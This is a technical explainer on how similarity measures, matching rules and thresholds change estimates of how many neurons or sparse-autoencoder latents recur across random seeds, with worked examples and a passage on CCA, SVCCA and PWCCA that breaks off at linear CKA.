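# How matching criteria and similarity measures change estimates of what recurs across random seeds

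## Seeds, units and the choices behind a recurrence fraction

To train a neural network, a program first sets its weights at random. These are the adjustable numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. The program then changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors, usually after shuffling the training examples. The random seed is the number that fixes the initial weights and the shuffling. A new seed gives a different network, but usually one that performs about as well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained one image classifier from four seeds, and the accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Researchers have since asked whether the parts that one such network has learned also appear in the others.

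Researchers usually report recurrence as a recurrence fraction, the percentage of units in one network that have a counterpart in another. A unit is whatever the comparison pairs up, such as a single neuron. Published values vary widely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports 1 to 5% for neurons, while *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports 30% and 42% for features that an analysis tool extracted from two other language models. Some of this spread comes from what the researchers compared, and some from the rule they used to decide that two units are the same. The rule can have a very large effect. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports 48.28% under a loose rule and 1.74% under a strict one for the same trained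 models.

The recurrence fraction matters because it bears on universality, the claim proposed by Olah and colleagues in *Zoom In* (2020) that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if universality holds, a detailed finding about one network should carry over to others, and researchers might one day compile a periodic table of circuits. Otherwise, months of manual work on the fine structure of one network would teach researchers only about that network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) expresses a similar hope for theory, because behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share and should therefore allow a simpler description than any one of them. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) cautions that a circuit found in a model of disease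 data does not count as an account of the disease until it has reappeared in models trained from other seeds.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where the internal representations themselves approach a common form. A low recurrence fraction for single units counts against strong universality but is compatible with weak universality.

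### What changes with the seed

A change of seed means different things in different papers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both the initial weights and the data order of their language models. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the contents of the training sequences also differed between runs. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both the initial weights and the data order in one experiment, and only the initial weights in the rest. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two sources. With five runs of a language model in each condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone therefore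 produced nearly as much variation in loss as both together, though these results don't show whether the same is true of the units inside the models.

Models trained from different seeds can have similar accuracy but answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared such models' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa settled around 0.5, although accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds.

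Suppose now that someone takes two such networks and compares unit 17 of a layer in one with unit 17 of the same layer in the other. The comparison is worthless, because the number 17 carries no information. A network with one hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is a constant, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and aⱼ holds the outgoing weights. This is a sum, and the order of its terms makes no difference. Take f(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 5·max(0, −x). Unit 1 responds to positive inputs and unit 2 to negative ones. Exchange them, each with its own outgoing weight, and unit 1 now responds to negative inputs, yet f(3) is still 6 and f(−1) is still 5.

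The same holds for any hidden layer of a deeper network. Reordering the rows of its weight matrix and its constants, and the columns of the next layer's matrix to match, leaves the output unchanged for every input. This property is called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of equivalent orderings at 10^3498 for a modest network with three layers of 512 units, and observe that only the seed determines which of them a training run reaches. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that no ordering is more likely than another if the initial weights come independently from one distribution per layer. Training from a reordered starting point leads to the reordered version of the original network, and both starting points are equally likely.

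### Comparing two units

Researchers therefore have to search for counterparts, and they usually start by comparing how units respond to inputs. They feed the same inputs to both networks and record an activation matrix for each, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each column contains one unit's responses to all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout, though some papers swap the rows and columns. Here are three columns from two imaginary networks, A and B.

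| Input | Unit 17 of A | Unit 17 of B | Unit 203 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The commonest measure of likeness between two columns u and v is the Pearson correlation,

r(u, v) = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²],

where ū and v̄ are the columns' averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Unit 17 of A has a correlation of −0.29 with its namesake in B and of exactly 1 with unit 203, whose responses are ten times as large but rise and fall on the same inputs. Li and colleagues chose correlation for just this indifference to scale. It is a sensible property, because in networks whose σ is max(0, x), the function called ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the output.

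The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), the cosine of the angle between them. The Pearson correlation is the same quantity computed after subtracting each column's average. This subtraction can reverse the sign, as it does for the two units numbered 17 in the table, which have a cosine of +0.39 but a negative correlation. Cosines can also make directions seem closer than they are. Klabunde and colleagues note that a value of 0.95 still leaves an angle of 18°, and 0.7, a common cut-off for a match, corresponds to about 46°.

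Cosine similarity is most useful when two units have directions in the same space. Neurons in separately trained networks mostly don't, because a deep neuron's incoming weights refer to the units of the layer below, and those units are in a different order in each network. Ainsworth and colleagues match neurons by their weights, so they have to search for the orderings of all layers together.

With sparse autoencoders the difficulty disappears. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector h, it computes

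z = σ(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where most entries of z are zero, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and b and c are learned constants. Each entry of z is the activity of one latent. Row i of E is the encoder direction of latent i, which decides when the latent is active; column i of D is its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ, either with a penalty on activity or with a fixed cap on the number of active latents. Latents have no natural order either, so the matching problem stays. But two SAEs for the same layer of the same network write into one space, and their decoder directions allow a direct comparison by cosine. The seed in such a study is the autoencoder's. Paulo and Belrose changed only the SAE's initial weights and kept the language model, the data and the data order fixed. Their percentages therefore concern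 what happens when one repeats the analysis, whereas those for GPT-2 neurons concern what happens when one retrains the network.

### A fraction and a score

The recurrence fraction is the share of units that have a counterpart, calculated as the number of units whose counterpart passes a test divided by the number of units considered. The similarity between two layers is a separate measure, but the two can be confused because both range from 0 to 1.

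The second calls for a score that compares two whole activation matrices. The most widely used is centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes its linear form, which subtracts each unit's average, tabulates the similarity between every pair of inputs for each network, flattens each table into a vector, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Because CKA never pairs individual units, a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the units recur.

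A layer of two units shows how much CKA and unit matching can disagree. In the first network, the layer's responses to four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second network has the same four points rotated by 45°. The rotation preserves all similarities between inputs, so CKA is exactly 1, but each unit in the first network has a best correlation of only 0.71 with the units in the second. The recurrence fraction is therefore zero with a cut-off of 0.75 and 100% with a cut-off of 0.7.

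### The choices in every estimate

That cut-off is one of seven choices behind any recurrence fraction, whether or not a paper discusses them.

The first choice is the similarity measure. Besides correlation, researchers have used mutual information (how much knowing one unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's) and, for latents, the cosine between encoder directions, decoder directions, or both. Jedryszek and Crook take the absolute value of the cosine, so two latents pointing in opposite directions count as alike.

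The matching rule then determines which pairs are candidates. It can pair every unit with its most similar unit in the other network, allowing repeats, or require a one-to-one assignment that uses each unit once. A third option is to accept only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. The rule also sets where to search. Li and colleagues look for a counterpart only in the same layer, while Gurnee and colleagues look anywhere in the other model.

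A pair counts as a match if its similarity passes a threshold. For latents, 0.7 has become customary. For neurons, Gurnee and colleagues use 0.5 on a corrected scale and say that no principled threshold exists.

The best of many accidental similarities is larger than a typical one, so matches need to be corrected with a chance baseline. Jedryszek and Crook give an average absolute cosine of about 0.035 for two random directions in 512 dimensions, for comparison with their autoencoders. The largest of 16,384 such cosines, the number of latents in one of those autoencoders, is about 0.18. Gurnee and colleagues estimate the baseline for neurons by randomly mixing the neurons in each layer and finding the best correlation with these mixtures, which they then subtract. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) raises a difficulty with comparing the resulting recurrence fractions between models of different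 sizes, because separating the effect of the subtracted maximum from a real difference in universality would require a baseline held fixed across sizes.

Correlations also depend on the inputs. A neuron that responds only to French text hardly varies on an English corpus, so its correlations there are mostly noise. Computing cosines between decoder directions requires no inputs, though the training data shaped both dictionaries.

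A recurrence fraction depends on whether its denominator includes dead latents, which is easy to overlook. Many SAEs contain these latents, which stopped activating during training. If a dictionary has 1,000 latents, 400 of them dead, and the 150 that recur are all live, the fraction is 15% of all latents or 25% of live ones.

The last choice is how many other seeds a unit must reappear in. If every unit in a set of ten runs has an independent 80% chance of having a counterpart in each other run, then 13% of units recur in all nine other runs, and practically all recur in at least one. If instead 80% of units always recur and the rest never do, both rules give 80%. The average over pairs of runs is 80% in both cases, so two runs are not enough to distinguish them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore estimate a separate reappearance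 rate for each latent, which is the share of other runs that contain a match. They call a latent stable if the rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of criterion is "not all that sensitive" on hard tasks, and that convergence is probably inevitable. Under their theorem, if two networks' activations agree at two consecutive layers up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift), then each unit that the task uses at the earlier layer must equal a unit of the other network, up to rescaling. The argument for ReLU networks is that a unit's output bends where its input crosses zero, and an affine map cannot remove a bend, so the bends of the two networks must coincide.

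The guarantee covers only a fraction of the layer's units, equal to the number the task requires divided by the layer's width. If a task needs 200 units and the layer has 1,000, it covers 20%. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the room for variation grows with the number of spare units, even when the function stays fixed. It also gives examples of networks that compute exactly the same function while their tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. For layers much wider than their task requires, the theorem leaves most of the recurrence fraction undetermined, so researchers have to measure it.

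## How matching rules and thresholds turn one correlation table into different fractions

Suppose a researcher records activations from two networks, A and B, and computes the correlation between every unit in a layer of A and every unit in the same layer of B. With four units per layer, the result might look like this.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
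| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With the similarity measure, inputs and networks now fixed, the recurrence fraction can still range from 1 in 4 to 4 in 4, depending on the matching rule and threshold.

### Max-correlation matching

Max-correlation matching takes the largest entry in each row. A1 and A2 both match B1, at 0.95 and 0.85, while A3 and A4 both match B2, at 0.60 and 0.58. All four correlations pass a threshold of 0.5, so the recurrence fraction is 4 of 4. At a threshold of 0.7, it is 2 of 4. B3 and B4 don't affect either fraction.

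Taking the largest entry in each column gives the matching from B to A. B1 gets A1 (0.95), B2 and B3 both get A3 (0.60 and 0.55), and B4 gets A4 (0.35). The fraction is now 3 of 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 of 4 at 0.7, so a figure from this rule means little unless the reader knows whether the denominator counts A's units or B's.

The rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether a particular unit of A has any counterpart in B, even if that counterpart also resembles other units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) chooses partners on one set of inputs and computes the reported correlations on another, so that chance matches don't inflate the result.

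### One-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment gives every unit of A a different partner and maximizes the total correlation. Four units allow only 24 pairings, but 512 units allow about 10^1166. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn developed in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all. It minimizes total cost, and the cost of a pair can be 1 minus its correlation. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the algorithm as transforming the cost table until it contains a set of independent zeros, one in every row and every column.

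In the example, the first step subtracts the smallest cost in each row from every cost in that row. This puts a zero at each A unit's best match (A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 and A4–B2). Columns B3 and B4 still have no zero, so the next step subtracts the smallest remaining cost in each, 0.05 for B3 and 0.23 for B4, from every cost in that column. This gives the following table:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
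| A1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| A3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| A4 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The zeros do not yet give a full pairing, because A1 and A2 each have only one, and both are in column B1. The smallest other entry in those two rows is 0.52, at A2–B4. Subtracting 0.52 from both rows creates a zero there, and adding 0.52 to column B1 keeps its entries from becoming negative. The zeros now give a full pairing: A1–B1, A2–B4, A3–B3 and A4–B2.

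This pairing must be the best one. Adding a constant to a whole row or column changes the cost of every complete pairing by the same amount, so it does not change their order. In the final table, no entry is negative and this pairing has a cost of zero, so no other pairing can have a lower cost. Its correlations are 0.95, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.58, with a total of 2.18 and a mean of 0.545. Three of the four pass a threshold of 0.5, and one passes 0.7.

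The assignment pairs B2 with A4, even though B2 is A3's best match and its correlation with A3 is slightly higher. A3 also correlates well with B3, whereas A4's correlation would drop from 0.58 to 0.35 without B2. A unit's partner in a one-to-one assignment therefore depends on the matches available to all the other units.

The assignment maximises the total correlation, not the number of pairs above a threshold. The second-best assignment in the example pairs units with the same number (A1–B1, A2–B2, and so on) and has a total of 2.15, but only two of its pairs pass 0.5. If the correlation between A4 and B4 were 0.39 instead of 0.35, this assignment would have the highest total, and the recurrence fraction would fall from 3 of 4 to 2 of 4 even though two units had become more alike.

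*Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses a simpler one-to-one procedure, which repeatedly takes the most correlated pair among the units still unmatched. In the example this gives A1–B1, A3–B2, A4–B4 and A2–B3, with a total of 2.05 and a fraction of 2 of 4 at a threshold of 0.5. Two papers could therefore both report "one-to-one matching" and get different fractions from the same table.

One-to-one assignment is the natural choice for measuring how closely network B lines up with network A after B's units are reordered. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, needed such a reordering to average the weights of two networks. They point out that one-to-one assignment uses every neuron, so the reordered network still computes the same function, while max-correlation matching doesn't guarantee this. In the example, rebuilding B from the A-to-B matches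 would produce a layer with two copies of B1, two of B2, and no B3 or B4.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

The third rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. A1 and B1 qualify, as do A3 and B2. A2 fails because its best match is B1, whose best match is A1, and A4 fails because its best match is B2, whose best match is A3. The fraction is 2 of 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 of 4 at 0.7. Starting from either network gives the same pairs.

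Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use this rule to count neurons shared by separately trained models because it filters out one-sided and noisy matches. The rule is useful for listing pairs to study with some confidence, but it gives a conservative estimate of how much recurs. For example, it excludes A2, which has a correlation of 0.85 with a unit in B.

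Dravid and colleagues also try a looser version, in which two units match if each is among the other's k most similar units. With k = 2, the example yields six pairs from four units, so dividing the number of pairs by the number of units no longer gives the fraction of units that recur.

| Rule | Pairs | Mean correlation | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-correlation, A to B | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2, A4–B2 | 0.745 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
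| Max-correlation, B to A | B1–A1, B2–A3, B3–A3, B4–A4 | 0.613 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| One-to-one assignment | A1–B1, A2–B4, A3–B3, A4–B2 | 0.545 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1, A3–B2 | 0.775 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour matching gives the highest mean and, at a threshold of 0.5, the lowest fraction, because it discards weak pairs before averaging. Its means are therefore not comparable with those from the other rules.

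### Why max-correlation matching never scores lower

The mean under max-correlation matching is always at least as high as the mean under one-to-one assignment. Write r(i, j) for the correlation between unit i of A and unit j of B, and π(i) for the partner that an assignment gives to unit i. Whatever the assignment,

r(i, π(i)) ≤ maxⱼ r(i, j) for every i,

because the partner π(i) is one of the units over which the maximum runs. Averaging both sides over all i gives the result, which Li and colleagues note for the sums. The same inequality covers fractions: if a unit's assigned partner passes the threshold, its best match passes too. The argument also works from B to A, with columns in place of rows.

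The gap between the two means is the average difference between a unit's correlation with its best match and its correlation with its assigned partner. In the example, this difference is 0.75 for A2, 0.05 for A3, and zero for the other two units, so the gap is 0.80/4 = 0.20, nearly all of it from A2.

Neither one-to-one assignment nor mutual nearest neighbours always finds at least as many matches as the other. Suppose units A1 and A2 have correlations of (0.60, 0.45) and (0.45, 0) with units B1 and B2, and a match requires a correlation of at least 0.5. One-to-one assignment maximizes the total correlation, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 0.90 instead of 0.60. Both pairs have a correlation of 0.45, so neither counts as a match. A1 and B1 are mutual nearest neighbours with a correlation of 0.60, so the supposedly stricter rule finds one match.

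### What opens the gap and what closes it

The two means are equal only if every unit's assigned partner is its best match or ties with it. If two units of A have the same single best match in B, the means differ.

The simplest cause is duplication. A1 and A2 in the example both resemble B1, which suggests that network A uses two units for something that B does with one. One-to-one assignment has to match A2 with another unit, and the best option without a larger loss elsewhere is B4, with a correlation of 0.10.

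More generally, two networks may devote different numbers of units to the same concept. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this explains the cases where one-to-one assignment did much worse on their image classifiers. If one network uses six filters for human faces and the other uses five, one of the six ends up with an almost unrelated partner. Suppose ten concepts fill a layer of 55 units. Network A gives six units to each of five concepts and five units to each of the others, and network B does the reverse. If any two units for the same concept count as a match, max-correlation matching gives 100%, while one-to-one assignment can match only five units per concept, or 50 of 55 (91%). Both figures are correct, because every unit has a counterpart but the networks divide their units among the concepts differently.

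A concept can also be split so that each part covers only some of its inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which one latent corresponds to several in another dictionary, each active on a separate share of the inputs. If a part carries a share p of the original latent's squared activity, the cosine between their activations is √p. Each part's similarity to the original is therefore 0.71 if there are two equal parts and 0.50 if there are four. At a threshold of 0.7, max-correlation matching counts the latent as recurring when it is split in two but not when it is split in four, although the parts together reproduce its activity exactly in both cases. All the parts have the same decoder direction as the original in this model, so their decoder cosine with it would be 1 in both cases.

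Units that share a best match don't always share a concept, though. In research on similarity search, hubness is the tendency of a few items to be the nearest neighbour of many others. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes it partly to geometry, since points near the centre of a data set appear closer to everything else. A unit of B could be the best match of twenty units of A for this reason alone. If those similarities pass the threshold, max-correlation matching counts all twenty as recurring, whereas mutual nearest-neighbour matching counts at most one, barring ties.

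The gap closes when all the best matches are different, because max-correlation matching is then a one-to-one pairing. This happens if B is a reordered copy of A with no duplicated units, or a slightly noisy copy whose units are sufficiently distinct. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about SAE latents, where small perturbations cannot change the optimal assignment if a positive margin separates distinct features. Suppose, for example, that every true pair has a correlation of 0.9 and every other pair 0.1. Moving k units to wrong partners lowers the total correlation by 0.8k. Errors of size e in the correlations can offset at most 2ke of this loss, so the optimal assignment stays the same as long as every error is below 0.4. The margin is tiny in the 4-by-4 example, where changing one entry by 0.04 was enough to alter the result.

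The condition is weaker for recurrence fractions. Units can share a best match without changing the fraction if their similarity to it is below the threshold, because they fail under either rule. Li and colleagues found that the two rules agree for most well-matched neurons. Paulo and Belrose found little difference for SAE latents, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who chose the max-cosine version of the rule largely because it takes much less computation.

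### Soft matching

One-to-one assignment is difficult when layers differ in size. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* describes padding the smaller layer with dummy neurons, but the surplus units of the larger layer then have no real partners and drop out of the comparison. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, replace pairing with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible.

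In their picture, each of the N units of A is a warehouse holding 1/N of the material, and each of the M units of B is a warehouse that needs 1/M. A transport plan P specifies the amount P(i, j) that goes from unit i to unit j. Every warehouse in A must send out all it has, and every warehouse in B must receive exactly what it needs. The soft matching score is the largest value of

Σ P(i, j) · r(i, j)

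that any such plan can achieve, which is a weighted average of correlations.

When the layers are equal in size, a plan may split a unit's material among several partners, but splitting cannot raise the maximum score. The permitted plans form a convex shape whose corners are the one-to-one assignments (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem), and a linear sum such as the score always reaches its maximum at a corner. The soft matching score of the 4-by-4 example is therefore 0.545, the mean under one-to-one assignment.

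If we remove B3 and B4, each unit of A still has a weight of 1/4, but B1 and B2 now have a weight of 1/2 each. The best plan matches A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 and A4 to B2, for a score of (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.58)/4 = 0.745. This equals the mean under max-correlation matching from A to B. Sharing a partner doesn't lower the score here because each unit of B has enough weight to match two units of A.

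Khosla and Williams use three small networks to show how max-correlation matching, which they call semi-matching, can mislead. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units that include a perfect counterpart for every unit of X and Y. The mean best similarity is 0 from X to Y but 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z. Someone who saw only the comparisons with Z might conclude that X and Y are alike. One-to-one assignment that leaves surplus units unmatched has the same problem, and under both rules a wide layer tends to look similar to any other layer.

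Soft matching gives 50% for X and Z. Each unit of X holds a third of the material, but its counterpart in Z can hold only a sixth. The remaining sixth must go to units with a similarity of zero, so the score is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

Max-correlation matching from Z to X would also have given 50% here, because three of Z's six units have no counterpart in X. The rules can still differ even when max-correlation matching is run in both directions. Let A have the units u, v and w, and let B have four copies of u and one each of v and w. Every unit in either network has a perfect counterpart, so max-correlation matching gives 100% both ways. Under soft matching, u has only enough mass to match two of its four copies, so v and w must each send half of their mass to the other two, and the score is 2/3. That is too low for a researcher who only wants to know whether the same features exist in both networks,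 but reasonable if the question is also whether the networks divide their units among those features in the same proportions.

The score is the same in both directions. When each unit's responses have length 1, a score s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s). This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to Z plus that from Z to Y. In the three-network example, the distances are 1.41, 1 and 1. The inequality also means that two networks that match a third perfectly must match each other perfectly, which rules out the false inference from the comparisons with Z. For n units, computing the score takes time proportional to n³ log n.

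The name "soft matching" is used for scores that measure different quantities. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds the plan in the same way but then correlates each unit with the weighted blend of its partners. This correlation can be higher than the unit's correlation with any single partner. For example, if a unit's response is an equal mixture of two uncorrelated units with the same variance, its correlation with each is 0.71, but its correlation with their equal blend is 1.

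Soft matching is sensitive to rotation, unlike measures such as CKA, so Khosla and Williams used it to test whether individual units matter. They compared image classifiers trained from different seeds while gradually rotating the activations of one. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, so the networks' units were more alike than arbitrary directions in the same spaces.

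A soft matching score is a mean and uses no threshold. Suvorikova and colleagues show how to get a fraction from a transport plan by adding up the mass sent to sufficiently similar partners. They treat equal weights as a special case of weighting latents by their activity.

### When the threshold decides the result

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes only the units whose match has a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, so the drop in the recurrence fraction depends on how many units are in that range.

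Suppose first that the similarities form two clusters, one centred on 0.9 with 40% of the units and one centred on 0.3 with the rest, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 are both four standard deviations from the nearest cluster's centre, so the fraction of units counted as matched is 40% at either one. Now suppose that the similarities form one broad hump with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The fraction is then 75% at a threshold of 0.5, 50% at 0.6 and 25% at 0.7. Near the centre, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the fraction by almost three percentage points. Any threshold between the two clusters recovers a real division between units that have a counterpart and units that do not. The single hump has no such division, so the split between matched and unmatched units comes only from the choice of threshold.

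Jedryszek and Crook use a threshold whose exact value doesn't affect their results. They exclude a latent as collapsed or inconsistent if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is 0.1 or less, and in their SAEs these cosines form two well-separated groups.

The similarities between latents from different seeds separate less cleanly. Paulo and Belrose again found two peaks, one for latents with a close counterpart and one for latents whose assigned partner is largely unrelated. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, and 0.33 where they did not. These averages support the idea of two populations, but 0.72 is so close to the customary threshold of 0.7 that the threshold probably cuts through the lower part of the upper group instead of falling between the groups. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that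 as they raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE they tested.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium exceeded 0.5 on their corrected scale, so their threshold selects the upper tail of the distribution. Small shifts in a tail affect few units but can change the count by a large factor. In the hump described above, for example, 2.3% of units lie above 0.9 and 1.0% above 0.95. A recurrence fraction of one or two percent should therefore be read as an order-of-magnitude estimate unless the paper shows how it varies with the threshold.

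Comparisons have often held up better than the fractions when the matching rule or threshold changes. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeated its tests of removing universal neurons with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, and found different absolute values but the same trends. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ordering of SAE types by stability across their whole range of thresholds. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of shared neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Loosening their mutual-neighbour rule produced more pairs but hardly changed this exponent.

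Changing the threshold can, however, reverse which of two pairs of networks has the higher recurrence fraction. Suppose the similarities are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in one pair, and a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the recurrence fractions are 98% and 60%. At 0.7, they are 2% and 23%. Readers can see such a reversal only if the fraction is reported at more than one threshold. Paulo and Belrose plot the fraction against the threshold, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

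## What SVCCA, CKA and representational similarity analysis measure

Every matching rule starts from a table of similarities between single units. Whole-space measures compare two layers without pairing their units. They take two activation matrices from the same n inputs, X with p₁ units and Y with p₂, and return one number. In the formulas below, each column of X and Y has been centered by subtracting its mean.

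A similarity score's meaning depends mostly on its invariances, the changes to the activations that leave it the same. Reordering the units must be one, because their order is arbitrary and varies with the seed. Some scores also stay the same under any rotation of the activation space. Others stay the same under any invertible linear map, even one that stretches a barely active direction until it dominates the layer. The more changes leave a score unaffected, the less a high value implies about individual units.

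### Canonical correlations and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is an old statistical method for relating two sets of variables. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The search then continues among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and yields ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left. The usual summary is the mean,

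ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p,

where p is the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Some papers average the squares instead.

A single calculation gives all the correlations. Let Q_X be an orthonormal basis for the columns of X, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 whose weighted sums can reproduce every unit, and let Q_Y be such a basis for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, the factors by which this matrix stretches space along its principal axes.

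This calculation depends only on the space the units span, so mixing them with any invertible matrix A leaves every ρ unchanged. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, were the first to use CCA to compare deep networks, and they considered this invariance a strength. That view is partly justified, because if a layer passes its activations X to a weight matrix W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged.

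Measures that are invariant to invertible linear maps can fail to distinguish between wide layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) states this as a theorem. Suppose two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, and each layer's responses to those inputs are linearly independent. Any such measure then gives both layers the same similarity to any third layer. For CCA that similarity is 1, because the units span every possible pattern of responses. The problem is milder for narrower layers, but two 500-unit layers of pure noise still have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs.

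SVCCA applies a singular value decomposition to each layer before CCA and keeps only the highest-variance directions, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues regard most low-variance directions as noise. In one layer of 512 neurons, they projected the activations onto the first 25 SVCCA directions, and the network kept nearly all of its accuracy.

They also describe a case in which CCA alone misleads. Layer A has 50 directions. Layers B and C have 200 each, including A's 50, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or with C. If the noise has little variance, truncation removes it from B. The mean score still doesn't separate the two cases, because its formula divides by the smaller width, and 50/50 is 1 both times. The number of directions kept does separate them, with 50 for B and 200 for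 C. Dividing the sum of squared correlations by √(p₁p₂) would too, since it gives 1 for A and the truncated B but 50/√(50 × 200) = 0.5 for A and C. Max-correlation matching from a narrow layer to a wide one has the same weakness as the mean score.

### Projection weighting

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, object that a plain mean treats all p directions as equally important. When they compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took the unsettled directions for noise and proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces the mean with

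PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's columns that CCA found, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column for unit j. A direction hᵢ therefore has more influence if X's units have large components along it.

The weights come from only one network, so swapping X and Y can change the score. Rotating X can also change it, because the absolute values depend on the individual units.

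*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* use a different formula, which sums the absolute values of hᵢ itself over the inputs. CCA usually gives all the hᵢ the same variance, which makes these sums nearly equal unless the responses have very different distributions. When the sums are nearly equal, the weighted mean is close to the plain mean it was supposed to improve on.

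### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues reject invariance to arbitrary linear maps and propose linear CKA,

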